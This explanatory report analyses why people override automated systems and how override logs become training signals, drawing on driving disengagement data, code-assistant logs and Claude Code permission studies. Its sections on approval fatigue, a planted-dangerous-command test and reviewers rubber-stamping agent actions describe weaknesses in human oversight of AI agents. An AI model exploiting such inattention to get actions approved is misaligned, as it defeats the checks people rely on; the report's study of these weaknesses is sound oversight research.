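# Separating safety, preference and convenience in human override logs

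## Human overrides and the records they leave

An override occurs when a person stops, replaces, edits or rejects what an automated system did or proposed. Drivers override self-driving software when they take the wheel, doctors when they dismiss a drug alert, and programmers when they reject a line of code an assistant suggested. Many systems record these acts, with some of the circumstances, in an override log. Developers read the logs to find faults, and some also use them to train the next version of the system. The effect of that training depends on why people overrode the system, which most logs do not record.

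When an automated car is about to turn left, its driver may grab the wheel for any of several reasons. A cyclist may be close while the car is still creeping forward, or the car may have picked the wrong lane on an empty road. The turn may be fine but the driver prefers another route, or the car may be slow to move at the junction when the driver is late for work. In all four cases, the log can show the same event, a disengagement, which is any switch from automated to manual driving. A disengagement that the human starts is called a takeover.

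Real drivers give reasons of all these kinds. Nordhoff and De Winter (2023), in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, interviewed 103 users of Tesla's driver-assistance software. Some had taken over when the car edged towards oncoming traffic in a left turn, others when it steered into a bike or bus lane or followed bad directions. One takes over when in a hurry, because the car "is probably slower", and several switch the software off because they enjoy driving. The interviewees came from online Tesla communities and 91% were men, so the interviews are poor evidence of how common each reason is.

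### Two questions and four types

Most of these reasons can be sorted by asking whether harm would have been likely without the override, and whether the person would still have overridden if waiting and checking had taken no time or effort.

| Why the driver took the wheel | Harm likely otherwise? | Override even if waiting and checking were free? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cyclist is close | Yes | Yes | Safety override |
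| The car chose the wrong lane, with nobody near | No | Yes | Fault correction |
| The driver likes another route | No | Yes | Preference override |
| The car is slow | No | No | Convenience override |

A safety override is one that a person makes because they expect harm if the system continues. It still counts as a safety override even if it was unnecessary, as when a driver brakes for a cyclist that the car had already detected. A convenience override is one that a person makes only to save the time or effort of waiting or checking.

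The two questions do not separate the middle rows of the table, where the person would have stepped in anyway. In these rows, an override is a fault correction if the result was wrong by a standard that other people share, such as the road markings. It is a preference override if the result was acceptable but the person wanted something else. The distinction is not sharp, because people disagree about what counts as wrong.

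The same questions apply outside driving. Suppose an assistant drafts an email and the user deletes the second paragraph. If the paragraph discloses a patient's diagnosis to someone with no right to know it, the deletion is a safety override. If it names the wrong meeting room, the deletion is a fault correction. If the user found the paragraph stiff, the deletion is a preference override. If the user deleted it to avoid checking six sentences of figures, the deletion is a convenience override, because the user would have kept the paragraph if checking it took no effort. *DoubleAgents* (2025) describes an email assistant whose instructions contain a rough version of one of these distinctions. The assistant learns from changes of style, such as "Thanks" in place of "Best regards", and ignores changes of content, such as dates.

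A programmer may reject a code suggestion because it would wipe customer records, because it does not compile, because they dislike the style of otherwise sound code, or because it appeared when they were already typing the line. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports complaints about timing in user feedback at a large technology company. One developer gave slowness as the reason for rejecting suggestions, and several rejected them when they came often enough to break concentration. Those are convenience overrides, and they don't indicate whether the code was good.

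One override can have two reasons. A driver interviewed by Nordhoff and De Winter described the car changing lanes for no purpose while a motorcycle came up fast from behind. The lack of purpose and the danger were each reason enough to cancel the manoeuvre.

Researchers who study text revision face the same difficulty. Lan, Zhang and Dragut (2026), in *Making Revisions Understandable*, separate the edit action (what changed) from the edit intention (why). They assume one intention for each single edit but allow several for a revised paragraph or document, so the intentions identified depend partly on how finely the text is divided. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, labelled 713 edited passages in medical notes that an AI system had drafted from recorded consultations. Their counts add up to 1,340 labels, almost two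 per passage. The edits range from changing a drug dose ("one pump" became "500 mg") to shortening "right arm" to "R arm". Guo and colleagues labelled what changed and deliberately did not infer motives. A wrong dose can injure a patient, so the dose edit looks like a safety override, but we cannot tell from the text alone why the clinician made it.

Some overrides fit none of the four types. A driver may remember an errand and leave the route, though the route was correct for the destination the car had. Drivers also disengage the software by accident when they pull too hard on the wheel. In a larger group of overrides, the person had information that the system lacked. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, studied developers' replies to CodeRabbit, an AI tool that comments on proposed code changes. In one case CodeRabbit recommended error handling for a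 new function, and the developer answered that none was intended at the prototype stage. The advice was reasonable given the information the tool had, and the refusal had little to do with taste. Such deliberate trade-offs made up 23.7% of the 17,500 rejected comments. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026), a similar study of several coding agents, found 112 comments that developers turned down because of an intentional design decision. Core developers, who know a project best, accounted for 81 of them, which fits the idea that the agents lacked knowledge of the project.

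### What a log entry holds

A typical entry in an override log records the time, the situation when the system acted, the system's output, and what the person did about it. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a human watched a program learn to play Atari games and could block its moves. Each record held only the state of the game, the move, and whether the human had blocked it. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) uses three items for a writing assistant: the context (the user's request and any surrounding material), the draft, and the user's edited version. If the user changes nothing, the draft and the edited version are identical.

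Commercial logs can contain much more detail without revealing more about the reason for a decision. Jiang and colleagues had 66,329 entries from a code assistant and list eleven main fields, including the code before the suggestion, the suggestion itself, the time it took to appear, the editor version, and any later changes to code the developer had accepted. The decision is recorded as a yes or a no. They note that acceptance and rejection events alone are not enough to explain or predict what developers decide. The complaints about slowness and interruption came from 25 separate feedback records.

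Even a recorded rejection can be ambiguous. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* describes a modified code-completion plugin that reports acceptance when the user presses Tab, and non-acceptance when ten seconds pass without a Tab or the user makes some other edit. The plugin therefore reports the same value for a programmer who spots a security hole and one who turns away to answer the phone. In *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion*, de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues (2026) at the software company JetBrains likewise treat a suggestion as a negative example whether the user ignored it or pressed Escape. This training label drops a distinction that their data contains, since they count explicit cancellations separately when measuring how users feel about the product, reasoning that these are more likely to signal frustration.

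Some logs include a reason for the override. According to Electrek's *Tesla now forces drivers to give feedback when intervening on ‘Full Self-Driving’*, an update in April 2026 made Tesla drivers choose among Preference, Discomfort, Navigation and Critical after each takeover, or leave a voice note. Several drivers said they tap an option at random to clear the screen.

Logs also usually lack evidence of what would have happened without the override, because the person intervened before anyone could find out. "You don't know if it would have turned itself because you intervened," one Tesla driver said, and Nordhoff and De Winter concede that some of the takeovers they heard about may have been unnecessary. It is just as hard to tell from a log whether the person would still have intervened if waiting and checking had no downside, because the person never faced that choice.

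Overrides of text are easier to judge later because the rejected draft survives. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025), expert tutors checked every message that an AI model drafted for pupils in a mathematics trial, and edited or rewrote 926 of the 3,617 drafts. A review after the trial found no harmful content in any draft and factual errors in only five. As far as the reviewers could tell, none of the 926 overrides was a safety override. The most common apparent motive for a change was the pace of the lesson (44.3%), followed by clarity (33.6%) and tone (19.5%). An AI model proposed the initial motive labels and people then checked them, so the motives are inferred from the text rather than reported by the tutors as they edited.

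### Four ways to make a training signal

A log entry does not change a model until someone turns it into a training signal, which is a number, an example or a comparison that an algorithm uses to adjust the model. There are four common ways to do this. Below, *x* is the situation, *y* is the system's output and *y′* is what the person replaced it with.

The most direct conversion treats *y′* as the right answer. This is imitation learning, which trains a model to do what a person did in the same situation. For edited text, Misra and colleagues train the language model to maximize the average log-probability of the users' versions *y′*, given *x*. In robotics, the model being trained is a policy, a rule that takes a situation and returns an action. *UniIntervene++* (2026) traces the use of takeovers in robotics to DAgger, an algorithm that asks an expert for the correct action in situations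 the learner's own actions have led to, and to HG-DAgger, which lets the supervisor decide when to step in. Takeovers are valuable because they show the robot how to recover from its own mistakes, which flawless demonstrations cannot do.

Imitating human overrides assumes that the person did better than the machine, which is not always true. For *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot and tended to step in when its progress stalled. The human's action was better in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, judged by an estimate of how well the task could go from there. Imitation can also fail when an override reflects personal preference. *Who Taught the Robot That?* (2026) uses scripted users who interrupt a delivery robot over its path, its speed or where it sets an object down. One of them likes the object just outside the target zone, so a robot that faithfully imitates this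 user fails the task.

Another conversion ignores *y′* and treats the override as a penalty in reinforcement learning, where a model tries actions, receives a number (the reward) for each, and shifts towards the actions with higher rewards. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, gives an example from the code editor Cursor. An accepted suggestion gets a reward of 0.75, a rejected one gets −0.25, and showing nothing gets 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25. The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also depends on the suggestion's size.

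A penalty can also grow with the size of the correction. Misra and colleagues use the edit distance between *y* and *y′*, roughly the number of small insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. This distance can be a poor measure of a correction's importance. In the tutoring log, one tutor deleted an emoji and another corrected the highest common factor of 6 and 9 from 2 to 3. Counted in characters, each edit has a distance of 1. A third tutor replaced a request to explain a correct answer with the explanation itself, to keep the lesson moving, and that edit has a distance of 74.

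Another weakness of penalties, whatever their size, is that they indicate what to avoid but not what to do. For example, a self-driving car could avoid every override by staying parked. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) shows that when interventions carry little information, a policy can avoid all of them and still not solve the task.

The entry can also become a preference pair, two outputs for the same input with one marked as better. The pair records only that *y′* is better than *y*, so *y′* need not be ideal. The user may have stopped editing halfway. Developers often use such pairs to train a reward model, which learns from human judgments to score any output. In the standard formula, the probability that a person prefers one output to another depends on the difference between their scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, and the higher-scoring output becomes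 almost certain to be preferred as the difference grows.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) combines these pieces. Typically, hired annotators compare pairs of outputs from a language model, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce outputs that score well, with an extra term that keeps it close to the original model. Some methods skip the reward model. Direct preference optimisation, which Misra and colleagues apply to edits, trains directly on the pairs, and RLinf takes the reward from the user's keystroke. Misra and colleagues also consider a learned cost model, in effect a reward model with the sign reversed, which predicts how heavily a user would edit a given draft. They note that a person wrote one of the two texts in an edit pair, whereas RLHF annotators usually compare two outputs of the model.

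The last conversion leaves the original model unchanged and uses the override as a label for a filter, a separate model that holds back outputs it predicts people will reject. Jackson and colleagues report that GitHub Copilot had such a filter in 2022, which suppressed any suggestion scoring below 15%. They instead retrained Cursor's own model to produce fewer bad suggestions. Saunders and colleagues built a filter for safety. After four and a half hours of human supervision, a "Blocker" trained on the stored yes-or-no labels replaced the human in stopping moves.

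The JetBrains filter and the Blocker both learn from yes-or-no labels, but the labels differ in meaning. Saunders and colleagues blocked only actions that an overseer would find unacceptable under any circumstances, and allowed merely poor ones. In their example, a car that is still learning may drive slowly but may not hit a pedestrian. Every block in their log therefore has the same meaning, whereas a rejection in the JetBrains log can come from broken code, a matter of style or a badly timed suggestion. Pooling gives all these rejections the same label or weight, so a filter trained on pooled labels learns how likely a rejection is but not what was wrong.

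## Why people override when they do

Pooling would do little damage if developers could later work out people's reasons from how often they overrode the system. A simple model of the decision shows why they cannot. Suppose a person weighs four things on a common scale:

- *h*, the harm they expect if the system continues
- *t*, the mismatch between the system's output and their taste
- *d*, the cost of delay, including the effort of watching and checking the system
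- *c*, the effort of intervening

The person overrides when *h* + *t* + *d* is greater than *c*. Harmless errors count towards *t* because the person gets something other than what they wanted. The model therefore treats fault corrections and preference overrides alike.

People are not perfectly consistent, so the model gives a probability:

P(override) = sigmoid((*h* + *t* + *d* − *c*)/*s*)

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), turns any number *z* into a probability. The probability of an override is 50% when the reasons for overriding balance the effort. The noise *s* determines how sharply the probability changes around that point. When *s* is small, an override is almost certain even if the reasons only slightly outweigh the effort. When *s* is very large, the probability stays close to 50%.

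### Different reasons, same probability

Consider three events on a drive, with *c* = 2 and *s* = 1.

| Event | *h* | *t* | *d* | Sum | P(override) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cyclist is close | 2.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 3 | 73% |
| The driver dislikes the route | 0 | 2.7 | 0.3 | 3 | 73% |
| The car waits at an empty junction | 0 | 0.4 | 2.6 | 3 | 73% |

In every row the sum exceeds the effort by 1, so the probability of a takeover is sigmoid(1), or about 0.73. If each event happened a thousand times, the log would contain about 730 takeovers for each, whatever the drivers' reasons.

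An override rate *p* determines only the value of (*h* + *t* + *d* − *c*)/*s*, which must equal ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). This is one equation with five unknowns. A longer log of the same kind of entries gives a more precise estimate of *p* but does not add a second equation. Methods that fit such a model to data therefore need extra information that relates to one term more than the others, such as whether a cyclist was nearby.

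Changes in the effort of intervening can also make override rates misleading. Suppose the sum is 3 and a designer replaces a menu with a single button, which cuts *c* from 4 to 2. The override rate rises from 27% to 73%, although the system behaves as before.

### When nobody objects

The same arithmetic applies to actions that people let through. If someone expects harm of 3 but stopping the system takes an effort of 5, the chance of an override is only 12%. Most of the time, the log would show a harmful action that nobody opposed.

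Even that assumes the person was paying attention. If only a fraction *a* of people look closely enough to judge, the probability of an override drops to *a* × sigmoid((*h* + *t* + *d* − *c*)/*s*). The absence of an override may therefore mean that the person was content, objected too mildly to act, or never looked.

One test of these ideas comes from Claude Code, a program made by the AI company Anthropic in which a language model edits files and runs commands for a programmer. It can ask for permission before running a single command, and it can present a plan for the whole task. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an approval rate of 93% for prompts and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention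 to what they approve.

Most commands are probably safe and routine, so a high approval rate does not prove inattention. Testing whether people read the prompts requires planting a command they ought to refuse. Anthropic did this with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran.

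Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In the model, this decline is consistent with either a smaller *a*, if people stop reading, or a larger *c*, if people who want to finish find it more tiresome to stop and object.

The study probably overstates how careless programmers are with their own work. The testers were paid to get through tasks on projects that were not theirs, so they would have had little to lose if a file was destroyed. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who had reached their fiftieth prompt may have been quicker to click from the start. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the result to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check. Still, the result is hard to explain if most of the testers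 were reading the prompts carefully.

The two sets of figures give a rough idea of how informative an approval is. Suppose that 1 in 100 commands is dangerous, that users approve 97% of the safe ones, and that they approve dangerous ones as often as the testers did (86.4%). About 0.9% of approved commands would then be dangerous, barely less than the 1% among all commands. A rejection would be more informative, but only about 4% of rejected commands would be dangerous. The 1 in 100 is invented, and the testers may not resemble ordinary users. But if the approval rates are roughly right, a developer who labels approved commands "safe" and rejected ones "dangerous" gets poor labels in both groups.

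Some approvals do not involve a decision about the particular command. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves certain commands in advance, and many of these rules covered almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. In those sessions, the lack of a rejected prompt is not evidence of what the user thought of any particular command.

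Companies can measure this kind of inattention in their own staff. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends habituation testing, in which reviewers receive proposals with planted errors and the system blocks those proposals before they take effect. It also recommends recording how long each approval takes and how often reviewers edit or reject proposals. If approvals are a formality, the agent is in practice more autonomous than the company claims in its policy.

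The gap between commands and plans is harder to interpret. In the model, going from a 3% rejection rate for commands to 39% for plans requires the balance of reasons over effort to rise by about three times *s*. Part of that rise may come from a larger *t*, since people care more about what gets built than about how. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used an AI classifier to attribute the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. A bad plan can also waste more time than a bad command, and people may read plans more closely because they see fewer of them. The two rejection rates are not enough to separate these explanations, and they certainly don't show that plans are thirteen times as dangerous as commands.

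### Experienced users interrupt more

People can also stop Claude Code while it is working. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users, with around 10 sessions behind them, interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%. A turn is the work that follows one message from the user. Experienced users also let the agent run without any manual approval more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%.

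Anthropic's explanation is that new users rarely need to interrupt because they check each action in advance, whereas experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. If that is right, a higher override rate can go with greater trust. Anthropic also mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks and that the default settings steer newcomers towards approving each step. People who keep using a tool for hundreds of sessions may also differ from those who try it ten times.

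Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The fall is per session, so it does not contradict the rise per turn. But readers could easily draw opposite conclusions about trust depending on which users and which denominator they choose.

The same study lists common reasons for interrupting. The right-hand column below compares them with the four types of override.

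| Reason for interrupting | Share | Closest type |
|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% | Fault correction, or information the agent lacked |
| The agent was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% | Mostly convenience |
| The user had enough help to go on alone | 7% | None |
| The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% | Preference |
| The user changed the requirements | 5% | None |

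These reasons are inferences. Anthropic's model Claude examined 500,000 interruptions, along with what was happening in each session, and grouped similar ones. The researchers merged some groups and edited their names, but privacy rules prevented them from inspecting the sessions by hand, and they did not ask the users for their reasons. The shares total 68% because the list covers only common reasons.

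The list does not include preventing harm. Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, and the remaining 32% may include more safety overrides, but these do not seem to be a large share. The last three rows, 19% of all interruptions, do not suggest that the agent did anything wrong. Training on every interruption as a penalty would discourage the agent from, for example, helping enough that the user could carry on alone. Interruptions also miss much of what users object to, since users in the public sessions collected for *SWE-chat* (2026) pushed back after a turn more often than they interrupted one.

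### Trust and fatigue at the wheel

In a car, trust should reduce *h*, because a driver who trusts the software expects less harm from the same manoeuvre. *Take-Over Intention during Conditionally Automated Driving in China*, a survey of 277 drivers in Hefei, supports this. Drivers who saw more risk tended to trust automated cars less, and trust was an important factor in whether they intended to take over. The survey measured stated intentions, which may differ from what drivers do on the road.

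Evidence from real driving is older and harder to interpret. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed reports from companies that tested self-driving cars in California in 2014 and 2015. Google and Mercedes-Benz had counted disengagements by the car separately from takeovers by the driver. The monthly counts rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.73 (1 would be a perfect match). They conclude that drivers who see the software fail lose trust and take over more often. They also found that drivers reacted more slowly to failures as they accumulated miles, and they attribute this to growing trust.

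The correlation may have a simpler cause. Software that often disengages on its own probably also drives worse the rest of the time, so drivers would have good reason to take over more even if their trust never changed. Google also had about 1.1 disengagements per thousand miles and Mercedes-Benz had about 980, so differences between the two test programmes could account for much of the pattern.

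Inferring trust from the absence of a takeover is even riskier. *Do you trust me?* concludes that participants trusted a car that seemed to drive itself, because most of them did not intervene when it swerved to avoid a sudden obstacle. A hidden experimenter was steering. The study did not measure trust with a questionnaire, and some participants may have been too surprised to act.

A much larger record shows that many takeovers have nothing to do with trust. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of cars with driver assistance. The vehicle data records when the system switched off but not why. To study how drivers respond to traffic, the researchers had to remove takeovers made just before a turn, lane change or stop at a light, and those whose context was unclear. That left 6,206 takeovers,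 or 38%.

For some of the remaining cases, Wang and Zhou measured something close to *h*. They fitted a model of how drivers brake just after taking over behind another car, then used it to simulate what a human would have done in the moments before the takeover. Takeovers were more likely when the assisted car was closing the gap faster, relative to the distance left, than the simulated human would have been. Fear of a collision would explain this, but so would a dislike of late braking in a driver who fully expects the car to stop. Nordhoff and De Winter interviewed a Tesla driver who reported braking manually "80% of the time" when traffic slows, despite being "pretty sure it would stop".

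Such caution can be reasonable, because *h* depends on both how likely the outcome is and how bad it would be. If a driver puts the chance of a crash at 1% and rates its harm at 400, then *h* is 4. With *c* = 2 and *s* = 1, the driver takes over in 88% of such cases. If the 1% is accurate, 99 out of 100 of those takeovers are unnecessary in hindsight, but they still count as safety overrides.

Even with a detailed record of the scene, a reviewer can infer the wrong reason for an override. One driver in the same interviews switched the software off near a woman standing on a corner with her dog. The driver thought the car would probably not hit her but might turn so clumsily that she would think badly of whoever was driving. A reviewer watching the camera footage would see a pedestrian and a takeover, and would probably label it a safety override.

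Fatigue can increase overrides in one system and reduce them in another, depending on whether overriding ends the supervision or prolongs it. Several Tesla owners said they turn the software off when they are tired, because watching it takes more concentration than driving. For them, fatigue raises *d*, the burden of supervising, and overriding brings relief. People who approve commands seem to override less when tired, because the quickest relief from a permission prompt is to click "approve".

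### Instructions to take over early

Professional safety drivers also act on instructions. According to Dixit and his co-authors, the companies in California told their test drivers to take control as often as they felt necessary, for comfort as well as safety. An instruction like this lowers *c*, because drivers no longer have to justify a takeover that turns out to be unnecessary. If *h* and *s* are 1 and *t* and *d* are 0, reducing *c* from 3 to 1 raises the chance of a takeover from 12% to 50%. The additional takeovers are precautionary and happen without any change in the car.

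Flower, Calvert and Parkhurst (2024), in *Experiences of the Safety Operator Role in the MultiCAV Project*, interviewed six experienced bus drivers who supervised an automated minibus in Oxfordshire. Their trainer had told them "if in doubt, take back control". At first they did so "for every small reason", often because the bus took a different line through the road than they would have. After several weeks, one of them estimated that the bus needed help only once or twice per circuit. But the bus had crept forward at one junction on the first day, and the operator who had been driving was still nervous there months later.

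On the later, longer route, operators also took over less for safety and more to spare passengers a harsh stop they knew was coming or to keep to the timetable. In the model's terms, *h* had fallen, and *t* and *d* accounted for more of the remaining takeovers. At one bridge with traffic signals, operators had orders to drive manually, so takeovers there did not reflect any judgement about how well the bus was driving.

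The interviews suggest that the instruction increased takeovers, but they cannot prove it. All six operators received the same advice, so there is no group to compare them with. The operators were also nervous at first, and the trainer encouraged them to relax and override less. The bus improved over the same months. No one checked the operators' accounts of their takeovers against vehicle data.

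A cautious policy can hide whether the bus would have hit the kerb if left alone. In the early weeks, operators routinely took control when the bus came close to the edge of the road. One of them later pointed out that it had never hit the kerb while driving itself, but added, "maybe we didn't give it the chance". In the last week of the first service he stopped intervening, and the bus did not touch the kerb. On the later route, another operator held back at a roundabout because the bus usually corrected itself, and it went up on the kerb.

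## Disengagement reports from self-driving car tests

California has required companies that test self-driving cars to report disengagements to its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) every year, and the data go back to 2014. Many studies of self-driving cars rely on these reports, including the study of trust by Dixit and his colleagues. The latest set, which the California DMV (2026) released in February, covers more than nine million test miles. Two months later, the state approved rules that replace the reports with a narrower kind, because many of the recorded takeovers had little to do with safety.

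### What companies had to report

*Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a section of the California Code of Regulations, counts a switch to manual driving as a "disengagement" only when "a failure of the autonomous technology is detected" or when "the safe operation ..." the test driver to take control immediately. For cars without a driver, the second condition is that the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public requires someone to turn the system off.

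Under a strict reading, the reporting rule excludes preference and convenience overrides. A test driver who takes the wheel to follow a more pleasant road doesn't have to report it. Fault corrections are harder to classify. If the car picks the wrong lane on an empty road, nobody is in danger, so the driver's takeover is reportable only if the lane choice is a "failure" that someone has "detected".

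The phrase "safe operation requires" leaves even more to the company's discretion, because it does not specify who decides whether a takeover was necessary, or when they decide. Suppose a driver brakes for a cyclist and the recording later shows that the car was already slowing down. The driver had good reason to think that safety required a takeover, but an engineer reviewing the recording could reasonably conclude that it did not. A company could therefore defend either reporting the event or leaving it out.

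The DMV seems to have read the old rule broadly. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* for the new regulations describes the old rule as covering "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions", although the rule's text is much narrower.

For each disengagement, the company had to state:

- whether the car was capable of operating without a driver, and whether it had one at the time
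- the type of road, such as a freeway, a street or a parking facility
- who started the disengagement: the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger
- the facts that caused it, in language a non-technical person could understand

Companies also reported how many miles each car drove in autonomous mode each month. The third item distinguishes takeovers from disengagements by the car, but no item is specifically for the driver's reason, as Tesla's menu is. The reason appears only if someone mentioned it in the description.

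### The same driving, different counts

Apple changed its threshold for reporting disengagements partway through a reporting year. Until June 2018 it counted nearly every disengagement, and from July it counted only "important" ones, those that might have led to a safety problem or a traffic violation if nobody had stepped in. Its filing for December 2017 to November 2018 lists 69,510 disengagements in 79,745 miles. In a letter to the DMV, Apple reported 28 important disengagements in 56,135 miles since July.

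Almost all of the year's disengagements therefore came from the other 23,610 miles, at a rate of about three per mile. Under the new threshold, Apple counted one every 2,000 miles, a rate nearly 6,000 times lower. Apple's software may have improved over the year, but hardly by that much, so most of the drop must come from the change in counting. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) called Apple's annual figure "absolutely ridiculous" and noted that different teams report different things.

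Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, reduced its count in another way. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024), an analysis for the US Department of Transportation, reports that Waymo simulates what would have happened without the takeover and leaves out disengagements where nothing bad would have happened.

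Differences like these make comparisons between companies close to meaningless. *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests* (Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues, 2026) cites published rates from 0.0002 to 3 disengagements per mile, a 15,000-fold range. Statewide totals are no better, because one company can dominate them. Apple filed 73% of the reports for 2022 (5,982 of 8,216) and 49% of those for 2023.

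People still use the counts as safety scores. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, criticised the delivery-robot company Nuro because its cars averaged 646 miles per disengagement in 2025, down from 2,044 in 2024. The average may have fallen because Nuro's software got worse, because the company moved its tests to harder streets, or because it told its drivers to take over sooner. The two averages are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

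### Sorting the reports by technical cause

Researchers have tried to learn more from the reports by sorting their descriptions into categories. Boggs, Arvin and Khattak did this in a 2020 study of the "who, what, when, where, and why" of disengagements, which Khan and colleagues summarise. The 2020 study started with 159,840 disengagements from September 2014 to November 2018, over 3.7 million miles, and analysed 5,731 of them.

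Most of the loss came from two companies that described every takeover by a human with the same phrase, "operator takeover", although they gave technical causes when the car disengaged itself. Boggs and her colleagues dropped about 147,000 reports from these two companies, or 92% of the total. Apple must have been one of the two, because all the other companies together had only about 90,000 disengagements. Apple's broad counting had therefore added tens of thousands of overrides to the public record with no explanation of why they happened.

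The researchers also left out planned tests, events in parking facilities, disengagements outside the conditions the car was designed for, and reports with an unclear cause or initiator. They sorted the rest as follows.

| Category | Share of 5,731 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 35% | The car plans an improper movement |
| Hardware and software | 26% | A communication fault |
| Perception | 21% | The car misreads a traffic light |
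| Environment and other road users | 12% | Construction blocks a lane |
| Control | 7% | The car brakes too hard |

Humans started 75% of these disengagements, but the categories describe the car or its surroundings. An override filed under "control" because "the car braked too hard" could be a safety override if a truck was close behind, or a preference override if the road was empty and the driver disliked the jolt.

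Khan and colleagues repeated the exercise for 2022 and 2023, when test drivers started 89% and 84% of disengagements. They acknowledge that drivers take over out of caution, personal preference or courtesy to other road users, and that many had instructions to take over whenever in doubt. But none of their 38 detailed causes covers these motives. The causes fall under six functions of the driving system and one group for outside factors, such as another driver's illegal manoeuvre. The only other labels are "unknown" and one for drivers who switched the system off by mistake, which applied to just two descriptions.

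Prediction was the most common category, with 24% of the reports whose cause was known. It covers reports that the car misjudged where another road user would go. Planning came next with 21%, then perception and general system problems with 17% each. Outside factors accounted for only 1%.

Even these technical causes are probably not reliable. The 14,778 reports for the two years contain only 542 distinct descriptions, because companies reused the same sentences. Test drivers wrote them in response to prompts from their employers, and some of the prompts changed between the two years. Planning fell from 30% of reports in 2022 to 9% in 2023, while prediction rose from 19% to 30%. Some of that shift came from companies entering or leaving the programme, and some may have come only from new wording.

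Language models can do the sorting faster. Khan and colleagues asked Google's Gemini Pro to categorize each 2023 description, giving it similar 2022 descriptions that they had already sorted by hand as examples. It agreed with the human label for 95% of the 2023 reports. When each distinct description counted only once, agreement fell to between 74% and 78%, so much of the higher figure comes from repeated descriptions. Older text-classification methods scored between 34% and 53%.

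Even a model that matched the human labels perfectly would recover only the technical category of each disengagement. If a company writes "operator takeover" for every intervention, a classifier cannot infer from that phrase whether the driver took over out of fear, out of annoyance or to save time.

### A scale that allows for unnecessary takeovers

Seegert and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich tried to separate necessary takeovers from precautionary ones. They fitted a Volkswagen van with an adapted version of Autoware, an open-source self-driving system. Over four days in September 2025, the van made 26 trips and drove 236 km by itself through towns, on rural roads and along a stretch of highway. A safety driver sat at the wheel, and a remote operator could also step in.

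They recorded 30 disengagements. Their definition covers any unplanned event in which a human takes control to change how the car steers, brakes or accelerates, whether or not anyone was in danger. An expert then went through the recordings and assigned each event to one of five levels:

- **Critical safety failure:** without the intervention, an accident was highly probable.
- **Precautionary:** the car was misbehaving but would probably have recovered by itself.
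- **Regulatory violation:** the car was about to break a traffic rule, with no immediate danger.
- **Operational deadlock:** the car had stopped safely but could not work out how to continue.
- **False positive:** the car was driving safely and legally, and the driver stepped in from discomfort or caution.

The events break down as follows.

| Level | Events | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Critical or precautionary | 13 | Eight lost track of an object, two involved a hidden vehicle, two lost the link to the steering, one misjudged the car's position |
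| Regulatory violation | 3 | The car misread a red light |
| Operational deadlock | 8 | Six were behind vehicles parked in the lane |
| False positive | 6 | Five were on the approach to an object the car had detected, one at a stop line |

The written account does not assign every one of the 13 events in the top row to one of the two levels, but some were plainly critical. Twice the software lost its connection to the vehicle during a turn, and the van nearly hit the edge of the road. In another case the software lost track of a bus directly ahead and started to accelerate into it.

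The scale also shows how much a disengagement rate depends on which events are counted. Over the same distance, the van had one disengagement every 7.9 km counting all 30 events, one every 9.8 km without the six false positives, and one every 18 km counting only the 13 critical or precautionary events.

The levels only partly match the reasons for an override. Critical takeovers are necessary and precautionary ones probably are not, but both are mostly safety overrides. Regulatory violations are mostly fault corrections. Deadlocks would normally be fault corrections too, because waiting does not clear a parked vehicle out of the way. But Autoware could not distinguish parked vehicles from a queue at a traffic light, and taking over behind a queue that would soon have cleared is a convenience override.

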